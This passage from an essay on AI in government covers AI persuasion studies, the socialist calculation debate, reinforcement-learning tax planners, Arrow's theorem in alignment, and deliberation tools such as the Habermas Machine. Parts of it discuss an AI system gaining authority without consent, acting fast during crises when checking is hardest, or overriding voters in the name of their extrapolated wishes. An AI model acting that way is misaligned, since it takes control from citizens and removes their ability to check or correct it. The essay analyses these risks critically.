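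AI could also make bargaining easier. A city could use it to estimate what a reform would cost each of ten thousand households and negotiate with all of them at once, which no staff of officials could manage. That would help with people who would lose a little and want a modest, immediate payment. It would help much less with the elite in the earlier example, which already knows the figures and doubts that the citizens would pay. AI monitoring might reveal a broken promise within hours, but someone would still need the power to punish it.

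There is much more evidence on persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 online participants chatted with an AI system or a human persuader. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who chose the political issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about something neutral, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a test of fundraising, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. A conversation with a professional canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and a conversation with an AI raised it by about 21 pence.

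The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote almost 300 words at a time with hardly any delay, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to a debater's speed and length, they made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could rarely tell them apart.

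When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Even a short-lived effect could decide a referendum, so a government might use AI to win support for a water charge in the week before a vote. The family that owns the cement company could use it to defeat a reform, and may have more money to spend. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could go to those who can best afford such systems, or to the companies that build them, though cheap access might also help small campaigns.

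The experiments provide little evidence about the people who do the blocking, because a participant loses nothing by changing his mind in an online survey, while a gang that accepts a public water system loses its income. Persuasion could work on the voters around such people, and in a democracy that may be enough to overcome their opposition.

Hall strengthens his proposal by conceding that many political problems come from "conflicts of values and positions that no amount of intelligence can undo". An AI delegate can show a voter that a tariff costs her more than she thought, but two well-informed voters may still disagree about whether to protect steelworkers.

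### Paying the losers out of growth

Growth could reduce the share of national output needed to buy off opposition. The payments that would end extreme poverty equal 16% of national output in the average country studied. If output grew by 10% a year for ten years, it would be 2.6 times as large, and the same payments would take about 6%. The actual share would probably be lower, because growth would lift some families out of poverty without any payment.

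Advanced AI might also ease the commitment problem. In the earlier example, the citizens gain 100 from reform and the elite loses 80, so even if the citizens promise the elite their whole gain, it agrees only if it thinks the chance of being paid is at least 0.8. If new technology doubled the citizens' gain to 200, they could promise up to 200, and the elite should accept even if it thinks the chance of being paid is only 0.4.

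But power is also worth more in a richer country. If the elite's loss doubles as well, to 160, the chance of payment has to be 0.8 again, just as it was before the growth. The outcome depends on where the new income comes from. A ruler can seize a mine more easily than income spread over millions of small farms and shops, so growth from farms and shops is more likely to make a deal possible.

Relying on growth is partly circular, since the reforms that losers block are often the ones that growth requires. Amodei answers that part of the growth would need no reform. Mobile phones spread across Africa through ordinary markets, and he expects better energy technology, transport drones and building materials to spread in much the same way.

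### Why poor countries could gain little, or lose

The mobile phone may be a misleading precedent for AI in poor countries. In *AI won't be the next leapfrog miracle* (2026), Deena Mousa argues that mobile money succeeded in Kenya because it removed the constraint that was holding people back, and that AI often will not do the same. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. AI helps most with office work, but about 57% of workers in low-income countries work in farming. Detecting a tumour with AI helps little where patients cannot afford chemotherapy and radiotherapy machines are rare.

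Mousa disputes the idea that a useful enough technology brings in the investment it needs. She argues that electricity has been useful for 140 years without reaching everyone, and that investors gain little by fixing one bottleneck when several others remain. She says most of the gains from AI will go to the countries and companies that own it, though she accepts that an AI tool can do a lot of good where specialists are scarce and does not claim that AI will make poor countries poorer in absolute terms.

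Rethink Priorities sees a risk that AI could harm poor countries. These countries have most reliably grown richer by moving farm workers into export factories, which could compete because wages were low. That strategy will stop working if robots in rich countries become cheaper than those workers. AI is already taking over some of the call-centre work and basic coding that might have offered an alternative.

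Automation could also make politics worse. Rulers have often had to make concessions because they needed people to work, and rulers who can replace workers with machines need them less. Cheap surveillance would let rulers find organisers before a protest begins. Demand for AI hardware also raises the value of minerals such as cobalt, much of which lies in countries where elites already live off mining. The effects of automation and surveillance are predicted from theory more than observed, but the pattern with minerals is visible in Myanmar, where a boom in rare-earth mining helped finance the regime after the 2021 coup.

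The effect of these tools therefore depends on what their users want to do. AI can help a tax authority find what the rich owe, but an authority that does not want to collect from them will not do so, even if it buys the software.

### From advising to holding power

Advice does not persuade people who know they would lose from a reform, so supporters of delegation would let the AI enact it without their agreement. But people who can block a reform can usually block the delegation too, and they have the same reason to do so.

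Suppose someone proposes to hand economic policy to an AI system, and the elite that would lose 80 by reform has to agree. Let *q* be the chance that the system, once in charge, carries out the reform. Let *T* be the compensation the elite can count on, and *R* what it expects to lose by refusing. It agrees only if

*q·(80 − T) ≤ R*

In quiet times *R* is zero, and if the elite trusts nobody's promises, *T* is also zero. The condition then holds only when *q* is zero, so an elite under no pressure will accept an AI ruler only if it is sure the AI will leave things as they are.

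An AI system can also gain authority without anyone's consent when busy officials sign whatever it proposes. This may well happen with routine decisions, but it is less likely with the decisions that matter here, because a monopolist who stands to lose his monopoly has a strong reason to read the proposal before the minister signs it.

A crisis can make refusing bad enough for the elite that they might agree. When Italy nearly lost its lenders' confidence in November 2011, the main parties voted in a government of unelected experts under the economist Mario Monti. About a year later, after the worst of the panic had passed, the largest party on the right withdrew its support. A crisis raises *R* only while it lasts, so an AI system that received power this way would probably have to act quickly and make its largest decisions when people had the least time to check them.

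Outside pressure can have the same effect. In 2005 foreign donors, alarmed by corruption, persuaded Liberia's transitional government to let international experts co-sign spending in key ministries and state companies. Lenders could demand that an AI system co-sign instead. Amodei wants governments to adopt AI advisers in a way that respects self-determination, and a loan condition would be hard to reconcile with that principle, particularly if the system came from the lender's country.

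The remaining possibility is to raise *T* by protecting the people who would lose. During the negotiations that ended apartheid, the African National Congress offered white civil servants job security and agreed to share power for five years, which made it easier for the old government to give way. Giving an AI system control of the payments might help in a way that its advice could not. If neither side could change the system's mandate alone, the elite would have to trust whoever ran the system, rather than a future parliament, to keep paying. But the citizens would be agreeing to pay 80 to the people who had held their country back, and they could not later vote to end the arrangement.

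## Whether an AI could plan an economy

Amodei can imagine AI finance ministers but doubts that an AI could plan a whole economy. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether anyone could, in what is known as the socialist calculation debate. They mostly had human planners in mind, but much of the argument concerns what any central decision-maker can know, so it also applies to software.

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate over whether a state could plan an economy. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), he imagined a state that owns every mine, machine and factory. Citizens can still swap cigars for cigarettes, so consumer goods have exchange rates, but nobody buys or sells turbines, so turbines have no price. Mises thought the planners would be unable to choose sensibly between projects such as damming a river for electricity and extending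 a coal mine. Each project uses steel, cement, labour and time in different proportions, and without prices the planners cannot add up these inputs to see which project costs less.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could find the prices by trial and error. As Jacek Kochanowicz describes the scheme in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, a planning board would announce a price for every input and tell managers to minimise their costs at those prices. It would then raise the price of whatever ran short and lower the price of whatever piled up. In 1967 Lange claimed that a computer could solve the equations directly in less than a second, and he described the market as an old-fashioned calculating device. He still kept a place for markets, partly because some economies might be too complex for any computer.

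The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek published the most influential objection to central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He granted that if one mind had all the relevant information, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic, but he denied that one mind could ever have it. A shipper knows which steamer is leaving half empty this week, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Such knowledge is local and soon out of date, and much of it never enters the statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality. Prices let people act on it anyway. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less without knowing why.

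### What more computing power would solve

A planner would have to compute the plan, collect the data for it, and find out things that nobody knows until people trade and compete. Faster computers help much more with some of these tasks than with others.

Computing the plan is the easiest to illustrate. Suppose people want 100 tonnes of steel and 50 units of electricity for their own use. Making a tonne of steel takes 0.2 units of electricity, and making a unit of electricity takes 0.1 tonnes of steel. The total steel *s* and electricity *p* that the economy must produce are

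*s = 100 + 0.1p* and *p = 50 + 0.2s*

A computer can start with 100 tonnes and 50 units, add the inputs those amounts require, and repeat. After three rounds it reaches 107.1 tonnes and 71.4 units, both correct to one decimal place. With 20 million products that each use 100 others, a round takes about 4 billion simple operations, so a modern server could do 50 rounds in minutes. Computers used to be far slower. In a foreword to Mises's essay, Yuri Maltsev recalls the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko joking that the computers of the time would take 30,000 years to work out a consistent plan for one year.

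Choosing among many ways to make each product is harder, but computers can find good approximate answers to very large problems of that kind. The calculation also shows how much one more turbine would add to the plan, which gives the turbine a value even though nobody has traded it. If planners already know their goals and every production method, then Mises was wrong to think that only exchange can supply such values, but Hayek objected that planners don't have this knowledge.

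Collecting the data has become much easier since 1945. Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, oppose AI planning but accept that many factories already report their output in real time and that phones record a great deal about their owners. A database can hold the position and condition of every lorry in a country, so a planner no longer has to lump different lorries together. Language models can read reports that people write in their own words, but a foreman may sense that two workers should not share a shift without ever having put it into words. Gmeiner and Harper also warn that small errors can grow as they pass through the stages of production. Better sensors and honest reporting would help more with this problem than faster processors.

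Other facts do not exist until firms compete. Hayek observed that firms with the same equipment can produce at very different costs, and that keeping costs down takes constant effort. A shoe factory without rivals may honestly report a cost of $20 a pair, and its manager may never learn that $14 was possible. Demand for new products is also hard to know in advance, even for founders with every reason to predict it correctly. Gmeiner and Harper cite estimates that about 40% of new consumer products fail, and official figures showing that only 50.1% of American businesses founded in 2012 lasted five years.

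Boettke and Candela (2023) base their case in *On the feasibility of technosocialism* on the claim that advances in computation cannot replace the discoveries people make by competing. An AI might well guess better than company founders which products will sell, and it could try a product in a few shops before ordering more. But competitive discovery would also require that customers be free to refuse the product and that somebody gain by offering a better one. A planner who arranged this would have recreated much of the market.

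### How people respond to a planner

Even data that exist may be false if people benefit from lying. Suppose a planner has 100 tonnes of steel for two factories, each of which can use 60, and divides it in proportion to their requests. If both are honest, each gets 50. If one asks for 120, it gets 100 × 120/180, or about 67 tonnes, and the honest one gets 33. The honest factory will ask for more next year. Before long the planner can't tell from the requests how much steel each factory needs, and a faster computer doesn't help because it would still be working from false numbers.

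Hayek objected that managers would cheat under Lange's scheme. Gmeiner and Harper expect cheating to be a serious problem under AI planning too, and compare it to drivers putting mannequins in the passenger seat to use carpool lanes. An AI could catch some of the cheating, for instance by comparing a factory's steel requests with its electricity use. The planner could also charge for the steel, which would discourage managers from exaggerating their needs if they suffer when the factory loses money. Economists have designed auctions in which bidders do best by being honest, and an AI could run many of them at once. But an auction is a way of finding a price, so using auctions would bring back part of what planning was meant to replace.

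People can also undermine a plan without lying. The scheme for ending extreme poverty described earlier would identify poor families partly by their building materials. In a hypothetical village, 100 families live under thatch and 80 of them are poor, so 80% of payments to thatched houses go to poor families. Over five years, 30 of the poor families escape poverty. Without the programme, they would have bought iron roofs, leaving 50 poor families among 70 thatched houses, or 71%. With it, they keep the thatch to keep receiving the money, and only half of the payments reach the poor.

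This is an instance of the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a pattern in data collected under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the new policy. No amount of data on roofs from before the programme would have shown the change. A planner needs a model of why people act as they do, or a trial of the new policy.

### Teaching an AI to set taxes

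Income tax is a good test, because economists already have a formula to beat. Emmanuel Saez derived it in 2001. In simplified notation, the best tax rate on the next dollar that someone earns is

*rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a·e)*

*G* is the value society puts on an extra dollar for people at or above that income, compared with an extra dollar for the average person. *a* describes how quickly the number of people falls as income rises among high earners. The elasticity *e* is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep of each extra dollar rises by 1%. For the very rich, with *G* = 0, *a* = 1.5 and *e* = 0.25, the rate is 73%. If *e* is 0.5, the rate falls to 57%.

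In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) simulated a small economy in which 4 or 10 workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Some workers earn more per house than others, and all like income and dislike work. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, a simulated planner sets a tax rate for every income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

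The workers and the planner both learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. Each worker is rewarded for its own well-being, and the planner for a measure of social welfare. Training them together is unstable because the workers face constantly changing taxes, and the planner judges those taxes by the behaviour of workers who have not yet learned to respond to them. The researchers therefore trained the workers first, gradually increasing how much labour reduced their well-being and then exposing them to random taxes. Only after that did the planner begin searching for good tax rates, while the planner and workers continued to adapt to each other.

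In a simple one-step economy that fits Saez's assumptions, the planner arrived at nearly the same tax rates as his formula. In the world of wood and stone, it beat the formula. With four workers, it scored over 8% higher on a measure of well-being that gives more weight to people with low incomes, and over 12% higher on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

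The formula did worse partly because it treats each person's response to tax as independent of everyone else's. When the tax on high incomes rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, and the poorest workers earned less even though they did not pay that tax. A standard estimate from this world's data would be an elasticity of about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. Some high earners also learned to concentrate their income in certain years so that more of it fell into low-tax brackets, though they did not do this under a progressive schedule modelled on the American one.

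Zheng and colleagues say that their method avoids the Lucas critique because the simulated workers adapt whenever taxes change. That holds inside the simulation, but real taxpayers can also emigrate, hire accountants, work for cash or vote the government out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of the tax schedules depends on the welfare measure and on the assumption that nobody responds in ways the model leaves out. Zheng and colleagues say the results are not ready for use in real-world policy, and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), declines to endorse such use.

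The welfare measure can also reward results that a government does not want. *ADAGE* (2025) let an adaptive program set taxes in a more realistic economic simulator. Welfare rose well above its level in an untaxed market because households worked less, which would disappoint a government that wanted growth.

### Simulated taxpayers that use language

Newer simulations use language models to simulate taxpayers. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) created 100 workers from American census data and gave each a short biography. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels higher taxes punish success. A small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, chose each worker's hours. The same model also acted as the planner. It proposed changes to the seven federal tax rates, received the resulting change in welfare, and then made a new proposal.

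The planner's final schedule raised measured welfare by 93% compared with actual US tax rates in 2024. A Saez-style schedule, which the researchers tuned by searching outward from the language model's answer, raised it by 114%. These results put the tuned Saez schedule ahead, although the paper's abstract claims an improvement on Saez. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a language-model tax designer beat Saez's formula in another simulation. The ranking may depend a good deal on how carefully researchers tune the formula.

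The 93% gain is not a forecast for the United States, because much of it may come from satisfying opinions that Karten and colleagues wrote into the simulated workers' biographies. They set the penalty for dissatisfaction so high that a mismatch of one tax bracket halved a worker's utility. When the workers could elect the planner, two workers in a group of three kept voting each other in, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

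Models much stronger than this version of Llama are now available and may imitate taxpayers better. But even the best model in the *HouseholdBench* test did only modestly better than assuming no change, so a ministry would be unwise to substitute simulated households for real ones.

### Where defenders and critics still disagree

Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell make the best-known modern case for planning an economy by computer. In *Against Hayek* (2007), they treat prices as a telecommunications system and argue that this system loses information. Hayek thought it was an advantage that tin users don't need to know why tin has become scarce. But a manufacturer deciding whether to redesign a product would want to know whether a mine is flooded for a month or has run out for good, and a computer network could pass that on. Elsewhere they propose keeping shops where people choose what to buy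 and making more of whatever sells well, which would give planners some of the information that markets provide.

In *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, Dapprich and Greenwood also defend planning, and they argue that recent advances in computing make a difference to it. Gmeiner and Harper partly agree. They think AI seriously weakens the old arguments of Mises and Hayek against planning, but they still expect planning to fail because of unreliable data, incomplete goals and the incentives of the people who run it. They also think Cockshott and Cottrell say little about why anyone would follow the plan or invent anything new.

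History does not settle whether an AI could plan an economy. Soviet shops were short of most basic goods in the country's last years, but Soviet planners had poor computers and worked under a dictatorship that punished people for reporting bad news. China's rapid growth is hard to reconcile with Mises's argument, as Gmeiner and Harper point out, because the country had weak private property rights and a great deal of state planning. It is easier to reconcile with Hayek's, because the Chinese government left many decisions to local officials and let firms sell on the market once they had met their targets.

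The defenders are right about computation, and the gap in data collection is narrowing. The critics have the stronger case on discovery, because nobody has shown how a planner would learn the lowest possible cost of a shoe, or which new product people will want, without letting producers compete for customers. It may still be possible, but a government that handed its whole economy to an AI would be relying on a method that nobody has demonstrated even in a small country.

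### Setting one tax or one interest rate

Most of this objection does not apply when the task is narrow. *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (Conversable Economist, 2023) explains that opponents of central planning can still accept that governments redistribute income or reduce pollution. Mises himself observed that a state-owned company within a market economy can calculate its costs because it can use the market's prices. A tax authority has the same advantage. If it taxes carbon emissions, it sets one rate, and each factory uses what its own staff know to work out how to cut its emissions. A planner who told every factory what to change would have to gather all of that knowledge.

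An interest rate works in much the same way, and many governments already let an independent central bank set it. But the Lucas critique applies especially strongly here. Banks, firms and unions act on what they expect the rate to be next year, so they would study the AI's past decisions and adjust to them. A rule that fitted the old data could stop working once everybody knew the AI followed it.

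Deciding which companies get cheap government loans is much closer to planning. Each applicant knows more about its prospects than the lender does and gains by exaggerating them, like the factory that asked for 120 tonnes of steel. An AI is therefore better suited to setting a general rate than to choosing among companies, even if the same ministry does both.

Gmeiner and Harper suggest limiting an AI planner to small changes because its predictions are unreliable. Small changes to a single tax can also serve as experiments. A government could let the system raise the rate by one percentage point in some regions and measure how people respond. This gives better evidence than a simulation, although people may respond differently to a large change.

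Such experiments can help the government measure *e* from what taxpayers do, but someone still has to choose *G*, which is how much an extra dollar for the very rich counts compared with an extra dollar for the average person. Suppose *e* for the very rich is 0.25. Saez's formula then gives a rate of 73% if *G* is 0 and 57% if *G* is 0.5. Raising *G* from 0 to 0.5 lowers the rate as much as doubling *e* would.

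## Who sets the goals an AI would govern by

An instruction such as "end poverty" leaves many choices open, including the choice of *G*. A government that gave an AI system only this goal would also let it decide who counts as poor, whether to help the largest number of people or the worst off, how much to spend on people not yet born, and what the country should give up to achieve the goal. Nearly everyone supports ending poverty, perhaps partly because they haven't been asked about these details.

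### What "end poverty" leaves open

The poverty line is a choice, and a higher one makes the cash plan described earlier much more expensive. More data can show what a given sum buys in a village market, but it can't settle how much a person should be able to buy.

Even with a fixed poverty line, a government has to choose between reducing the number of poor people and reducing how poor they are. In a hypothetical village where the line is $3 a day, sixty people live on $2.50 and forty live on $1, and the government has $30 a day to give away.

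| Policy | People below the line | Total shortfall | Sum of squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 100 | $110 | 175 |
| 50 cents to each of the 60 people just below the line | 40 | $80 | 160 |
| 75 cents to each of the 40 poorest | 100 | $80 | 77.5 |

Paying the sixty people just below the line cuts the headcount most, but gives the forty poorest nothing. Economists who care about the depth of poverty often square each person's shortfall, so that being $2 short counts 16 times as much as being 50 cents short. By that measure the money should go to the forty poorest, which would not reduce the headcount at all. An AI system told to minimise the total shortfall would have no reason to prefer either policy, since every dollar that reaches a poor person closes the gap by a dollar. It would have to break the tie somehow, and the minister who wrote the instruction may not know that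 the two policies were tied.

Future people raise a similar problem. Suppose a government could use the same money to lift 100 people out of poverty now with cash payments, or 200 people in thirty years by building a dam. If it discounts future benefits by 1% a year, the 200 people count as about 148 and the dam is better. At 3%, they count as about 82 and the cash payments are better. Some reasons for discounting are factual, such as the chance that the dam fails, but others concern how much a person's future poverty matters.

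Policies also affect how many people are born. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) warns that there may be no satisfactory trade-off in such cases, citing the mere addition paradox. Start with a population whose lives are very good. Adding people whose lives are worse, but still worth living, does not seem to make the world worse. Then making everyone equally well off, with slightly higher average wellbeing, seems to make it better. Repeating these steps eventually produces an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, which most people think is worse than the start. These judgements rank the populations in a circle, so no formula can respect them all.

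The goal also does not limit what a government may give up to reach it. The village could find another $30 a day by closing its clinic, taxing the families just above the line or selling its forest.

### Adding up what people want

One way to fill these gaps is to ask people what they want and let the AI combine the answers. Suppose a region can afford one of three anti-poverty policies, and its voters fall into three groups of equal size:

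| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landless labourers | Cash | Schools | Irrigation |
| Parents in the towns | Schools | Irrigation | Cash |
| Small farmers | Irrigation | Cash | Schools |

The labourers and farmers prefer cash to schools, so cash wins that vote by two to one. Schools beat irrigation and irrigation beats cash by the same margin. Whatever the region chooses, two-thirds of its voters would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

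A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the region first votes on cash against schools, and the winner then faces irrigation, irrigation wins. If it first votes on schools against irrigation, and the winner then faces cash, cash wins. An AI system that only scheduled the votes could therefore choose the policy.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He considered any procedure that takes each person's ranking of the alternatives, with ties allowed, and produces a ranking for society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions on such a procedure:

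- Unrestricted domain: the procedure gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result always ranks all the alternatives from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never contains a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the result places *x* strictly above *y*.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preference for any *x* over any *y* always places *x* strictly above *y* in the result, whatever the others want.
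- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if each person ranks *x* against *y* the same way in two combinations of rankings, the result also ranks *x* against *y* the same way in both.

With a finite number of people and more than two alternatives, no procedure meets all five.

Majority voting breaks the social ordering condition, as the region's voters found. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a voter's ranking, avoids cycles but breaks independence, which makes it easy to manipulate. Suppose three voters rank four policies, with 4 points for first place and 1 for last. One voter puts cash first and schools second, and the other two put schools first and cash second. Schools win by 11 points to 10. If the first voter falsely ranks schools last, schools drop to 9 points and cash wins. An AI that collected opinions this way would soon face the same exaggeration as the planner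 dividing up steel.

### What Arrow's theorem means for an AI

A more intelligent AI could not get round Arrow's theorem, because the theorem limits what a set of rankings can support, however fast it is processed. Many voting rules treat every voter equally, but each of them breaks one of Arrow's other conditions, and somebody has to decide which one to give up. People sometimes draw too strong a conclusion from the theorem. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), for example, applies it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which raters compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones the raters prefer. The paper concludes that no unique voting rule lets developers do this while treating every rater equally.

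Sometimes people's preferences are similar enough that the problem does not arise. If voters are choosing only the size of a monthly payment, and each likes an amount less the further it is from her favourite, majority voting works. For example, if three equal groups favour $10, $20 and $40, a majority prefers $20 to either of the other amounts.

People can also supply more than a ranking. They might grade each policy as good, acceptable or poor, and the system could choose the one with the highest median grade. This method meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, but it depends on people meaning much the same thing by "good". If their standards differ widely enough, a theorem similar to Arrow's applies. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) lists other kinds of input, including approvals, probabilities and judgements about whether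 a claim is true.

An AI could perhaps also estimate how strongly each person feels. The economist Amartya Sen showed that this is not enough unless one can compare the strength of different people's preferences. AI researchers often rely on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) examines critically. If everyone, including the AI, follows standard rules of rational choice under uncertainty, and the AI respects unanimous preferences, then its goal must be a weighted sum of everybody's utility:

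*U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ*

The theorem does not supply the weights. Choosing them means deciding how heavily to weigh a shopkeeper's loss against a poor family's gain, which is much the same decision as choosing *G* or ρ.

Preferences alone may also be an inadequate basis for an AI's goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of taking a little money from Peter, who is very rich, and giving it to Paul, who is destitute. Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it, and neither view would change if Paul were the rich one and Peter destitute. A system that considered only their preferences would have to judge the two transfers alike. Arrow's conditions do not require this, but a careless designer could build it in.

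Developers already make such choices, often without describing them as political. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which standard training on human feedback gave minority groups too little weight. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that near-copies of an option can distort the result, which would matter a good deal if the AI also wrote the options.

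### A sharing rule that players voted for

Some researchers have tried to get the AI's goal directly from voters. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to design a money-sharing rule that a majority would vote for.

Four people played an online game together. In each round one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same sum, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the group. Each player privately decided how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it. Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of her 10 coins and three poor players each put in both of theirs. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three familiar rules would divide it like this:

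| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

If everyone gets an equal share, each player is tempted to keep their coins and rely on what the others contribute. Paying players according to the fraction of their coins they contribute favours the poor players, but the rich player gets back half of what she put in and has little reason to contribute.

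Koster and colleagues trained simulated players on data from earlier games to imitate real ones, and the AI searched for the rule that won the most simulated votes. Then 2,508 new people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under one of the familiar rules, and voted on which to use in a final paid round. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against payment by coins contributed and 54.5% against payment by fraction. In the most unequal groups, it won 47.4% against payment by fraction, not reliably different from a tie.

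The winning rule paid people roughly according to the fraction of their coins they put in, but gave almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. It also beat rules designed by 61 former players, whom the researchers gave about an hour's training and offered £2 for every vote they won. Of 244 new players, 62.4% preferred the AI's rule. Another version of the AI, trained on perfectly selfish simulated players instead of data on real behaviour, gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. The rich player stopped contributing, and 57.2% of people preferred the version trained on real behaviour.

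The experiment shows that an AI can find a popular rule that people had not thought of, in a game with a few pounds at stake. The researchers still chose the goal, winning a majority. The players got their starting coins by chance, so nobody could claim to have earned them, and they did not know that an AI had written one of the rules. Koster and colleagues accept that the method could let a majority exploit a minority and say the results do not support "AI government". In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Saetra and colleagues (2022) call the approach experimental economics with machine learning added. That seems fair, since the players could pick one of two rules but could not propose a third or argue with each other. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) have since reviewed how researchers use the same tools to design auctions and taxes.

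### Group statements written by an AI

The other well-known experiment was about arguing. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a mediator that became known as the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. One language model drafts statements that a group might agree on, and another predicts how far the participants will endorse each draft.

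The study had 5,734 participants, all in the United Kingdom. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes in detail the study's virtual citizens' assembly, which had a demographically representative sample. Groups of four or five people met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions for about 15 minutes each. Participants gave their opinions and ranked four statements written by the AI. They then criticised the winner, ranked four revised statements from the AI, and compared the best of these with the earlier winner. The researchers picked winners with the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs and can resolve a cycle by following the stronger majorities. Like any ranked voting method, it has to violate one of Arrow's conditions, in this case the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

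More than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). They rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only read each other's opinions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the first drafts reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the revised drafts gave minority views too much weight. That may be because people who disliked a draft had more to write about.

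A preference of 56% is a modest lead, and agreeing on a statement is much easier than agreeing on a policy. A group could unite behind "everyone deserves a decent standard of living" without settling any of the choices in the village example. Since the system searches for statements people will endorse, it may even favour vague ones. It could be more useful for setting goals if it also recorded where the group still disagreed.

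Later critics object to consensus as an aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports an argument by Volpe (2025) that Habermas never thought discussion should be organised to produce consensus, so a machine that optimises for it may work against people's freedom to reason together. Participation may also fall. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Without these sceptics, an assembly would reach agreement more easily but represent the public less well.

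*Habermolt* (2026) addresses a different limit, which is that few people have time to deliberate. A mediator can summarise thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back. Habermolt gives each person an AI representative that deliberates for them. This lets far more people take part, but the representative has to predict what its user would say about arguments the user has never heard.

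### Acting on what people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, took that idea much further in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a superintelligent machine should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together.

In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A follows his instructions but does not help him. Similarly, a voter might oppose cash payments only because she thinks the recipients will spend them on drink. If she is wrong, under the proposal she would count as a supporter of the payments.

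Yudkowsky's proposal would weigh the wishes of these better-informed selves by strength and clarity as well as by number, so a strong and settled wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. The system would act only where people's improved wishes agree, and would need much more agreement to push the world towards a particular future than to prevent a disaster. It would become more cautious as the improved wishes grew harder to predict or to explain to the people who supposedly hold them. If the wishes were too chaotic to work out, the system should stop and make the failure obvious.

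According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the proposal's two main problems are that it is extremely hard to carry out and that human values may not converge. The wiki also says Yudkowsky considered his essay on it obsolete almost as soon as he published it, because it conflated a way to start such a system with a description of a good world to live in. The proposal still requires a choice of weights, because weighing a strong wish against a weak one means comparing different people's preferences.

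The more serious problem for a government is that nobody could check the answer. A voter can say whether an official has understood what she wants now, but not what she would want after years of extra education. A ruler who wished to ignore an election could therefore claim to be serving the voters' deeper wishes. Yudkowsky, who saw this danger, thought people should act on a guess about a friend's wishes only as far as the friend would readily agree, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following someone's wishes while that person protests. By that standard, an AI could show the voter the evidence on alcohol and ask her again, but it could not vote for her.

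### Leaving the means to an AI

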